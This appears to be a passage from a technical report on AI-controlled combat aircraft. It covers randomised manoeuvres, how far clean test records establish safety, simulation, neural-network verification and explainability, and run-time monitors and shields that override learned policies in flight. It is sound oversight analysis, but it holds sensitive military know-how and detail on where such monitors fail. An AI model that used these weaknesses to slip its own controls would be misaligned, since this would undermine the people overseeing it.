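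More seriously, the bonus leaves every available action with some probability, as Eysenbach and Levine note. This is harmless if the actions are turning left and turning right, but dangerous if the policy can also release a weapon. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of releasing one wrongly at each decision, and made 50 decisions a second, it would have about a 16 per cent chance of firing at least once in an hour. Designers who want randomness should therefore confine it to choices in which every option is acceptable, and exclude weapon release.

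### Known odds within known limits

A commander could order a jet to stay inside an area of 60 by 40 kilometres, attack only aircraft that a person has designated, and return after 40 minutes. When a missile approaches, the jet randomly chooses which way to turn. The commander cannot predict the turn but knows the odds and, if the limits hold, where the jet can be, what it may attack and when it will return.

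*Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) shows how to calculate a policy of this kind. Given a task such as "never enter these areas, and eventually reach that one", the method finds a policy whose path is the least predictable among those that complete the task with a required probability. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2022) extends the approach to robots that operate indefinitely. Its policies complete the task with probability one while making the robot's long-run behaviour as unpredictable as possible.

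DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory helped fund the work of Savas and colleagues, but it is far from air combat. The examples are small simulated worlds in which the designers know the exact odds of every result and nobody reacts to what the agent does. Still, the mathematics shows that an agent's path can be uncertain even when the limits on its behaviour are certain.

This argument covers only deliberate randomness. Suppose a second jet runs a frozen network with no randomness, and it broke left in 50 of 100 test fights for reasons nobody knows. The commander might be given a figure of "50 per cent" for both jets. The first jet's coin still gives even odds in situations no one has tested, but the network's figure describes only the tests. If the network's choice depends on altitude, the second jet may break left every time on a low-level mission.

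An enemy who discovers that dependence, by studying a captured copy or watching enough fights, can predict every turn while the commander still believes the odds are even. Critics have good reason to worry about this, although "unpredictable by design" is a poor name for it because nobody designed it. The defenders of deliberate randomness are right about the coin, because the commander can know its odds in advance and testers can check them, but their argument does not justify using a network that no one understands.

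### Unpredictable moves and unpredictable effects

A commander can know the odds of a turn without knowing what it will lead to. Suppose that breaking left takes the fight over open sea and breaking right takes it over a coastal town. The jet stays inside its permitted area either way, but if it chooses by a fair coin toss, there is an even chance that any wreckage and stray missiles will come down near the town. The commander can forbid the jet to fire there but cannot stop the enemy from firing.

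If an aircraft chooses randomly between two turns and both lead out over empty sea, the commander can be indifferent to which one it takes. Limits on the aircraft's movements are therefore useful only to the extent that they also limit its effects.

PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) makes the related criticism that an operator will find it harder to predict where and when an attack will take place as weapons become more mobile. It calls for rules that limit how long and over what area an autonomous weapon operates. The commander's orders above include both limits, so the critics and defenders of bounded randomness largely agree on this point. The size of the possible harm also matters, because a tight patrol area would do little to reassure anyone about the most powerful munitions. Wallach told the UN meeting that states may differ over how much unpredictability they will accept, but that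 they must prohibit these munitions, such as autonomous submarines able to launch nuclear warheads.

Some effects of a move depend on how other people interpret it. A hard turn towards a border may look like the start of an attack, even if the jet chose it at random and would have turned back in time. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* cites a wargame by the American research organisation RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Although that finding is about speed, a sudden random turn also leaves the other side little time to work out what it means.

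### Friendly pilots and enemies who learn the limits

A pilot flying beside the jet needs to know more than the probability of each manoeuvre it might make. If the jet is 300 metres away and turns towards the pilot at five times the acceleration of gravity, it covers that distance in about three and a half seconds. In training, when two fighters are about to pass too close, the convention is that one pulls in and down while the other pulls up and away. This convention would fail if the jet chose its manoeuvre at random.

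Designers could prevent the jet from turning towards a friendly aircraft, but an enemy who sees the formation would then know which way the jet will turn, and the jet's chance of survival would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. They could have the jet announce each turn by radio, if the enemy cannot jam or intercept the message. Or both aircraft could carry the same secret list of random turns, so that the pilot's display shows the next one before it happens. The enemy still could not predict the turns, but the pilot would have to keep watching the display during a fight. Keeping the two aircraft at different heights is simpler, though it restricts the jet's manoeuvres.

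Any limit that an enemy knows can help the enemy in the same way. If the jet is at the right-hand edge of its permitted area, it can only break left. If this happens in one attack out of ten, its average chance of survival falls from 0.5 to 0.47. But an enemy who knows where the edge is will try to drive the jet towards it, and if that works half the time, the average falls to 0.35. An enemy who knows the time limit can wait until the jet has to go home. Savas and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. They gave an observer the agent's task and the exact odds of every move, and counted how many yes-or-no questions the observer needed to work out the agent's path. As they added places that the agent had to visit in a fixed order, without allowing it more time, the observer needed fewer questions.

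An air force could keep the limits secret, but an enemy who watches enough missions will probably infer some of them, and secrecy would keep civilians from learning which places to avoid. It could also enlarge the area so that the jet rarely reaches an edge. The jet would then more often be free to break left or right, but the commander would have to consider what lies beneath a larger area.

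## What can tests, proofs and explanations establish before deployment?

A commander who relies on an aircraft to stay inside its permitted area, or to attack only designated targets, needs evidence that it will do so. Before deployment, that evidence can come from testing the aircraft, proving mathematically that its software has some property, or explaining how its policy chooses actions. Air forces rely mostly on tests.

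### How much a clean record establishes

Let p be the probability that a controller fails in any one trial, where "failing" might mean leaving the permitted area. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials in a row without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually ask how large p could be while still producing such a clean record 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

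p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Failure rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if none of the X-62A's 21 flights up to September 2023 counts as a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent. Showing that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 trials requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 82 years of testing at one flight a day. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

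The 13 per cent is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of how often the agents failed. They may have been far safer, but the flights alone cannot establish that. Because the agents changed almost daily, the limit for any single version is higher. For a version that flew three times, it is 63 per cent.

The trials also have to be independent. If a frozen controller and its simulator both lack randomness, starting them from the same position 30,000 times produces the same fight 30,000 times, which counts as one trial. Testers therefore have to vary the conditions. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists conditions such as weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and the number of friendly aircraft. Together these could easily produce billions or trillions of combinations.

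With conventional equipment, engineers can calculate performance between the conditions they have tested. If they measure a wing's lift at 300 and 400 knots, they can work out the lift at 350. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning components may have no underlying physical model to support such calculations, so testers have to sample conditions much more widely. It recommends choosing each set of trials based on earlier results, so that testers learn as much as possible from a limited number of flights.

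### Do the trials resemble the war?

The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the tests. If an enemy jams the radar in one trial out of every thousand, 30,000 trials without a failure include only 30 with jamming. Those 30 cannot rule out a failure rate of about 10 per cent under jamming. In a war where the enemy jams the radar half the time, the overall failure rate could be nearly 5 per cent, almost 500 times the bound from all 30,000 trials. Testers who expect heavy jamming can include it in half the trials, but they can't do the same for conditions that no one has thought of.

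An enemy will also look for conditions that nobody thought of. The Department of Defense recommends adversarial testing, in which people or software try to make the system fail, but acknowledges that the testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong. No formula like 3/n applies to an unsuccessful search for weaknesses, because a different searcher may find one. For example, versions of KataGo trained against known attacks withstood those attacks but lost to new ones.

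Even a realistic trial can measure the wrong thing. Technical measures of a system's performance may not correspond directly to how well it performs in operations (CNAS, 2025). For example, an agent that keeps its aircraft's nose within a degree of the target scores well on accuracy, but that score does not measure whether the pilots flying beside it can work with it.

Some dangers can be found without a trial. The Department of Defense describes a team that used System-Theoretic Process Analysis to examine an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network before its flight tests. In this method, the team lists the commands that each person or program can give, then asks how each could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or did not come at all. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made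 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, the protection against leaving safe flight limits was inadequate, and it was sometimes unclear how control passed between the software and a human. The method gives no probabilities, and its results depend heavily on who applies it.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run 30,000 fights without risking an aircraft, but it adds its own error. The real failure rate can be no higher than the sum of two quantities:

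failure rate in simulation + mismatch rate

The mismatch rate is the share of fights in which the real aircraft would fail and the simulated one would not. After 30,000 clean simulated fights, the failure rate in simulation is at most about 0.01 per cent, but the mismatch rate has to be estimated from real flights. If testers recreate 21 real flights in the simulator and the outcomes agree every time, the mismatch rate could still be as high as 13 per cent, and so could the real failure rate. On this calculation, the 30,000 simulated fights do almost nothing to reduce uncertainty about the real failure rate.

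Engineers can compare an aircraft's speed, height and position with the simulator's predictions at thousands of moments in each flight, so one flight provides much more information about the physics than a single yes-or-no result. The Department of Defense advises them to check that the simulator reproduces both the average and the variability of the real results. Comparing flights this way works well for aerodynamics, which follows known equations, but less well for an enemy's tactics or radar, which testers may never have seen.

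The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether major weapons work, warns in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States can produce validated models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. DOT&E also reports a need for test aircraft with radars and jammers comparable to those of an enemy's best fighters, so live tests cannot easily make up for the missing models. In the 2025 financial year, it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy, both for lack of resources to validate the simulations.

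Testers can instead combine simulated and real trials by giving them different weights. If each simulated fight counts as a hundredth of a real flight, 10,000 clean ones add the equivalent of 100 flights to the 21 real ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate falls from 13 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. If each counts as a thousandth, the bound is about 9 per cent. The result depends mostly on the weight, which is a judgement about how far to trust the simulator.

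The Department of Defense treats simulation as a complement to live testing. It recommends government-owned simulators to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's goals. These should run the aircraft's actual software where practical. It also suggests testing the software first on a small drone, then on the X-62A, and then on the final aircraft. Each step adds realism, but results from a stand-in aircraft may not carry over to one that handles differently.

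### How much evidence survives an update

Strictly speaking, a retrained policy is a new system, so the count of clean trials goes back to zero. Repeating an air force's flights is harder than repeating all 30,000 simulated fights, which a computer can do overnight or over a few days.

The old measurements of the airframe, engine and sensors remain valid, and so does the check of the simulator's physics, provided the new policy stays within the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the old flights covered. But the air force loses its direct evidence of how the policy behaves in real flight against a real opponent.

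Engineers can estimate that loss by running both versions on the same situations. If the new version behaves differently in some important way in a share d of the fights, its failure rate can exceed the old version's by at most d. Suppose the outcomes and flight paths stay practically the same in 29,700 of 30,000 fights. The other 300 are 1 per cent of the total, so the old bound of 0.01 per cent rises to 1.01 per cent until someone has examined them. Replacing a map display might leave d at zero, but retraining can change many fights slightly, and someone then has to decide which differences are important.

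Changes to the rest of the aircraft also matter, because test results for one combination of aircraft and software are only indirect evidence about others. The Air Force has run RTX Collins's mission software on the YFQ-42 and Shield AI's on the YFQ-44, using a common government-owned architecture. Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026) quotes the service's conclusion that this separates mission software from particular aircraft. It is not public which parts of either company's software are learned. If a learned policy moves from one airframe to another, its weights stay the same but the aircraft responds differently to its commands. Two aircraft types and two software packages make four combinations, or forty if each package has ten versions.

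### Who does the testing

American military testers already have difficulty with weapons that contain no learned software. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported 26 system evaluations for the 2025 financial year and found the testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. The shortcomings included test versions that differed from the ones in service, poor simulations and ranges that could not reproduce realistic combat. In January 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported the office's warning that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies such as AI.

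In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half, arguing that much of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that former officials feared the Pentagon would lose an independent check. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts.

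*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes in February 2026. Outsiders also have less information. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website and that members of Congress were demanding an explanation.

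The Air Force is giving its Collaborative Combat Aircraft to operators early. Its Experimental Operations Unit flew one of them, the YFQ-44A, in an exercise that the service describes in *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), and held another exercise in Nevada in July. Most Air Force programmes go through a formal stage called initial operational test and evaluation, but the unit's commander did not mention it when he described the unit's plans. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* reports that another official called the omission deliberate and described the work as "really operator orientation".

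MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that the Air Force's operational test centre observed an exercise under a new rapid process. The centre's commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said that such exercises could provide data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process". That is plausible, because operators will probably try things that a scripted test would leave out, and pilots noticed the X-62A agent's excessive aggression. But the unit's commander also wants to "rapidly iterate", and every change to a learned policy restarts the count of clean trials.

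### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that software has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. A very small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ + h₂

Each neuron passes on its sum if the sum is positive and gives zero otherwise. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If the output is how sharply an aircraft turns, an engineer might want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Either neuron can reach 1, so a quick estimate allows an output of 2 and the proof fails. The engineer can then split the problem according to which neurons are active:

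- Both active: the output is 2a − 1, which is at most 1.
- Only h₁ active: the output is a − b, which is at most 1.
- Only h₂ active: the output is a + b − 1, which is at most 1.
- Neither active: the output is 0.

Four short calculations have covered infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could do. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can produce about 2 × 10^90 cases.

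In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that avoids going through most of these cases. It temporarily allows neuron values that break the ReLU rule, corrects them one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only for neurons it has to correct repeatedly. They tried it on networks that control no weapons, built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The designers already had a large table of scores for the possible turns, and trained 45 small networks to imitate it. Each network had five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side).

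Reluplex proved that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within certain distances and speeds, the networks tested never advise "clear of conflict". It also proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. It found inputs that violated some other properties, and these give engineers exact situations to fix. Some checks ran out of time.

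Current tools can handle much larger networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools. A tool gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 150 for a wrong one and scored nothing if it ran out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for each layer on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the limits are too loose, much as in the example above. The competition's tasks still include ACAS Xu, alongside much larger image-recognition networks. Even so, Ladner and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

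Proofs about the larger networks do not necessarily establish as much. A typical task is to check whether any small change to one picture could alter the network's answer, and a proof for that picture does not cover the next one. ACAS Xu's properties cover whole ranges of encounters, which is possible partly because five numbers describe each encounter. Each low-level network in Pope and colleagues' air-combat agent has about 40 times as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network.

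### From a network to a fight

A proof about a network assumes that its inputs are correct. If the radar places an approaching aircraft two kilometres to the left of its true position, the network may give the advice the proof guarantees and still cause a collision.

The proof may also differ slightly from the arithmetic on board, because many verification methods assume exact numbers while computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition used to accept violations within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could present a violation of it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules specify the reference software and no longer let such a borderline case overturn another tool's proof. But the details of the computation can still change how a case very close to the limit is classified. On an aircraft, engineers can allow for this by proving a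 stricter limit than they need.

A fight also involves many decisions in sequence. At fifty decisions a second, a network is used 500 times in ten seconds of combat, and each output helps determine the next input. For a network the size of ACAS Xu, a proof about the whole sequence would have to cover 500 copies of the network, with 150,000 neurons in total, as well as the equations for the aircraft's motion. The competition's older standard format could not express a property that involves using the same network more than once, but a new version released in 2026 can.

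A proof also has to assume something about what the opponent will do. If the opponent may do anything that physics allows, it is impossible to prove that the aircraft is never shot down, because that is false. If the proof assumes that the opponent uses known tactics, it no longer applies when the tactics change. Properties that depend only on the aircraft itself, such as never commanding a turn beyond its structural limit, are less of a problem because they can hold whatever the opponent does.

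A formal proof requires, above all, that someone can write down the property to be proved. This is easy for "the turn command never exceeds 1.5", but "the aircraft never attacks an airliner" requires a definition of an airliner in terms of radar returns or pixels, and people train networks to recognise objects precisely because they cannot write such definitions. Engineers could prove that no weapon leaves the aircraft unless the network's label is "enemy fighter", but this would not show that the label is right. There is also no formula for "use no more force than the situation justifies". The Department of Defense says a formal proof covers all circumstances that the specification defines, but cautions that the method may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

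### Explaining a policy

If engineers knew why a policy acts as it does, they might be able to predict what it would do in situations that no test or proof has covered. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers that seek such explanations, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action.

A common approach is to train a simpler model, often a decision tree, to imitate the network. Engineers can read the tree and may be able to verify it formally, but the proof applies to the aircraft only if the tree replaces the network in flight. At fifty decisions a second, a tree that agrees with the network on 99 per cent of decisions disagrees with it every two seconds on average. It could also be wrong every time in a rare situation that makes up less than 1 per cent of the data.

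*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from records of what an agent did and measures how well they match its behaviour for each type of action. In experiments that included simulated road traffic and warehouse robots, this revealed differences in learning that the overall score did not. For an air force, a low match for "break left" would be a useful warning that nobody yet understands when the aircraft does it. However, the method builds its rules from concepts that people supply, so if a policy responds to something nobody thought to name, the rules cannot include it.

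Saliency maps show how strongly each input affects the network's output. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, applied one to a simulated aircraft that had to cross a square of airspace, 40 nautical miles on each side, without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. The learned software chose at each step whether to turn left by five degrees, turn right by five degrees or fly straight on. It calculated an expected future reward, Q, for each choice and took the highest. The saliency of an input s was

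∂Q_max / ∂s

which is how quickly the highest expected reward changes when that input changes. The zone's coordinates had the highest saliency while the aircraft was passing it, and the target mattered most towards the end. Mehmeti and colleagues conclude that the agent shifted its priority from safety to its goal.

That conclusion goes further than the map supports. The map measures what affects the expected rewards, which may not affect the choice. Suppose the expected rewards are 10 for left, 9 for straight on and 8 for right, and moving the zone by a mile raises all three by 5. The zone then has high saliency, but the aircraft turns left in both cases. The zone also appears to have stayed in the same place throughout training, in which case the network never learned what to do if it moved. And a commander can't predict which way the aircraft will turn just from knowing that the no-fly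 zone is "important".

Other explanation methods include summaries, which select a few revealing moments from many fights. Reward decomposition splits the expected reward into parts, and might show that an aircraft accepted a higher risk of collision for a better firing position. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have made the aircraft act differently, such as the enemy being 500 metres further away. Counterfactual explanations come closest to what a commander needs for prediction, but Saulières notes that methods for producing them are under-represented in the field.

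Experiments on whether explanations help people understand or predict learned agents have had mixed results. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, 2019) showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. People who saw both a saliency map and a chart of expected rewards understood the agent significantly better than those who saw no explanation, but neither produced a significant improvement alone. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, 2020) had 120 people watch agents play StarCraft II. Those given explanations based on a causal model predicted the agents' actions better than those given other kinds of explanation.

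These results show that a good explanation can improve prediction in a game, but they are weak evidence that it would help a pilot with a few seconds to decide, or help in a situation unlike any it covered. Veronese and colleagues also criticise the field's reliance on user studies, which depend on the audience and lack shared measures. A person who believes a convincing but wrong explanation may predict the aircraft's behaviour more confidently but no more accurately.

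For now, explanations are probably most useful to engineers as a guide to further testing. If a decision tree suggests that an aircraft always breaks left below 1,000 metres, a tester can check this by flying it there a hundred times in simulation.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

Tests, proofs and explanations can together support a limited but useful claim about a frozen policy. An air force might be able to state that version 12 left its permitted area in fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulated fights, that the simulator matched a certain number of real flights under listed conditions, and that the network never commands a turn beyond the aircraft's structural limit for any input within a given range. It could also list the situations where engineers cannot explain the policy's behaviour. A commander could compare this evidence with the planned mission, and would have reason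 to refuse to deploy the aircraft if the mission involved heavy jamming and the tests did not. The evidence would not establish that the policy identifies targets correctly in a war unlike the tests, which is one reason to keep monitoring the aircraft in flight.

Even this claim no longer holds once the policy starts to change. The Department of Defense describes test results for a system that learns in use as only a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which might be sensible in a forest but useless in a desert. A system may also forget how to handle important situations because it seldom meets them. The Department still sees a possible military advantage in learning during use, because an enemy has time to learn how a fixed policy behaves.

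Testers could evaluate the learning process instead of a single policy. They might let the software update itself 300 times in simulation, each time from different experience, and check every resulting policy. If all 300 passed, the chance that an update produces a bad policy would be at most about 1 per cent. But checking each policy to the standard of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 fights per policy, or nine million in all. The result would also hold only if the software learned the same sort of things from real combat as from the simulated fights.

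Alternatively, the aircraft could collect experience while the air force holds back each update until the new policy has passed the same tests and proofs as the old one. This restores most of the evidence that those tests and proofs provide, but the aircraft can't adapt during a fight because its policy stays fixed between updates.

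## How can a learned controller be kept within limits during flight?

A learned policy that has passed every test may still do something dangerous in a situation that nobody tested. Engineers can guard against this by adding a simpler program that checks the policy's commands in flight and overrides the unsafe ones, a method they call run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a filter between the main controller and the aircraft. The filter repeats the same steps many times a second:

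1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a steep left turn.
2. A monitor predicts where the action would take the aircraft, and whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep it within its limits from there.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it could not, a backup controller takes over, or the filter substitutes the closest safe action.
5. Once the learned controller's proposals are safe again, it gets control back.

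The monitor has to look ahead because an aircraft can be within its limits and already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must never come within 30 metres of its leader. Suppose it is 31 metres away and closing at 50 metres per second. It is still within the limit but will cross it in a fiftieth of a second whatever it does. If it can reduce its closing speed by 30 metres per second every second, it needs about 42 metres to stop closing, so the monitor has to act when the two aircraft are still about 72 metres apart.

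The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it therefore gets no harder to verify as the controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not verify it again when they change the controller. This makes retraining less of a problem, because the monitor's test record still applies even though the new policy has none. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the "safety trip" system on the X-62A with letting teams update their agents and fly them again within hours. The new policy may still fight badly within its limits, and Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

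### From Simplex to an aviation standard

An early version was the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented at a 1998 control conference as a way to upgrade a control system safely while it runs. Engineers could try an experimental controller on a working machine because a simpler, trusted one was ready to take over. Later work, such as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), develops the idea further.

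The standards organisation ASTM published a run-time assurance standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft. It divides the system into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. The standard also allows developers to upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component "may still contain surprises" and relies on the architecture to stop them from affecting safety.

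An aircraft that uses a standard architecture still needs permission to fly. In 2024, Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was still no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, Breaking Defense reported.

### The system that pulls F-16s out of dives

The monitor with the longest service record, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots and has flown on F-16s since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

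Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted "two recover" over the radio three times. At the third call, the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

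AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving at least 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Three-quarters of F-16 deaths come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. Air Combat Command reports that tests before its introduction included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights, without a failure. If those trials were independent, they rule out a failure rate above about 0.18 per cent under the test conditions, whereas the X-62A's 21 flights rule out only rates above 13 per cent. Testers could collect so many trials because the system does one short manoeuvre, which they could trigger about 16 times per flight.

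The F-35 received the system in 2019. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, as Aviation Week reports, and Israel will fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### When must the monitor act?

Suppose a learned controller puts a jet into a 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second, and the backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull-out. At the bottom of the pull-out, gravity cancels 1 g of the wings' pull, which leaves 4 g to bend the path upwards. The radius of the curve is then about

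V² / (4g) = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,600 metres

and the height lost before the jet is level is

1,600 × (1 − cos 60°) ≈ 800 metres

The monitor has to act before the jet descends to 800 metres above the ground, because the jet also needs time to roll its wings level and build up to 5 g. A one-second delay adds 217 metres at the jet's current rate of descent. With a further 150 metres for errors in the terrain map and altitude, the monitor has to act at about 1,160 metres, a little over five seconds before impact.

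| Conditions | Height needed, without the margin for errors |
|---|---|
| Immediate 5 g pull-out at 250 m/s | 800 m |
| One-second delay | 1,010 m |
| Speed 10 per cent higher | 960 m |
| Only 4 g available | 1,060 m |
| All three changes together | 1,520 m |

The estimate assumes flat ground, no wind and constant speed. A real jet may speed up during the delay and slow down in the pull-out. The estimate also subtracts a full 1 g for gravity throughout, although in a 60-degree dive only half of gravity acts against the turn. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation for the pitch angle that corrects this and reduces the estimate from 800 metres to 750. The gravity error is on the safe side, but the others may not be. Adding a large margin to cover them all would make the monitor interrupt low-level manoeuvres the jet could have completed safely.

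### A safety function

Engineers can apply the same reasoning to other limits by writing a safety function h, which measures how much room the aircraft has left. They then require that

h ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The first condition says that the aircraft must not run out of room. The second says that the less room it has, the more slowly it may use it up. When h reaches zero, it may not fall any further. Engineers call a function that works this way a control barrier function.

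In the dive, h could be the jet's height minus the 1,160 metres it needs to recover. If α is 0.5 per second, h may fall at up to 200 metres per second when h is 400 metres, but at only 50 metres per second when h is 100 metres. The jet is losing height at 217 metres per second, so the filter starts to correct the dive when h is 433 metres, at a height of about 1,600 metres. If α is 2 per second, the filter starts at a height of about 1,270 metres and has to correct more sharply. Height alone would be a poor choice of h, because it is still positive one metre above the ground, when it is too late for the jet to pull out.

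In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues flew a filter based on this theory on the X-62A. The filter blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, instead of switching between them. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from a limit, and the backup gets more weight as the aircraft approaches one. Over five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g. The aircraft stayed within the altitude and position limits throughout, but exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g because the response of the real controls was more complex than in the model.

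No learned agent flew in these tests. A filter that can stop a hostile human pilot should also stop many bad commands from a network, though a network might push against the limits in ways the pilot did not think of. The filter acted earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. In some tests, the aircraft rapidly lost speed, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch angle and angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air).

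### Shielding

Researchers often call a filter around a learned policy a "shield", especially if it also operates during training. One type removes forbidden actions before an action is selected. Suppose a policy assigns a probability of 0.7 to turning left, 0.1 to flying straight and 0.2 to turning right, but a left turn would cross a boundary. The shield removes the left turn and rescales the other two probabilities, so the policy now turns right with probability 0.67 and flies straight with probability 0.33.

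The same policy can produce different behaviour when a filter acts after the choice. If the policy chooses left and the filter replaces this with the closest permitted action, the aircraft always flies straight on. Both methods keep the aircraft within the boundary, but anyone predicting its movements near the boundary has to know which method it uses.

### What the monitor costs

The most informative experiments with learned controllers come from simulators and small drones. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that flies a quadrotor between obstacles using a depth camera. In demanding simulations, a safety filter intervened in 13 per cent of control steps. At a target speed of 7 metres per second, the filter raised the share of successful runs from 52 to 75 per cent and lowered the average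 speed only from 6.99 to 6.79 metres per second.

More than half the runs at 9 metres per second still failed, even though the filter is supposed to guarantee mathematically that the drone avoids collisions. That guarantee covers only obstacles the drone has detected and assumes the drone can accelerate as the filter commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, at low speed, the filter's corrections could be large enough to stop the drone from making progress.

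Shielding reduced performance more in a simulated F-16 whose learned software controlled only the throttle. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) required the aircraft to stay close to a set speed at the end of each run. In the hardest conditions, with sensor noise, delays and an inaccurate aircraft model, the shield raised the share of runs that met this requirement from 60 to 95 per cent, or from 12 to 19 of 20 runs. In ordinary conditions, where the policy always met the requirement without the shield, adding it increased the time taken to settle at a new speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds.

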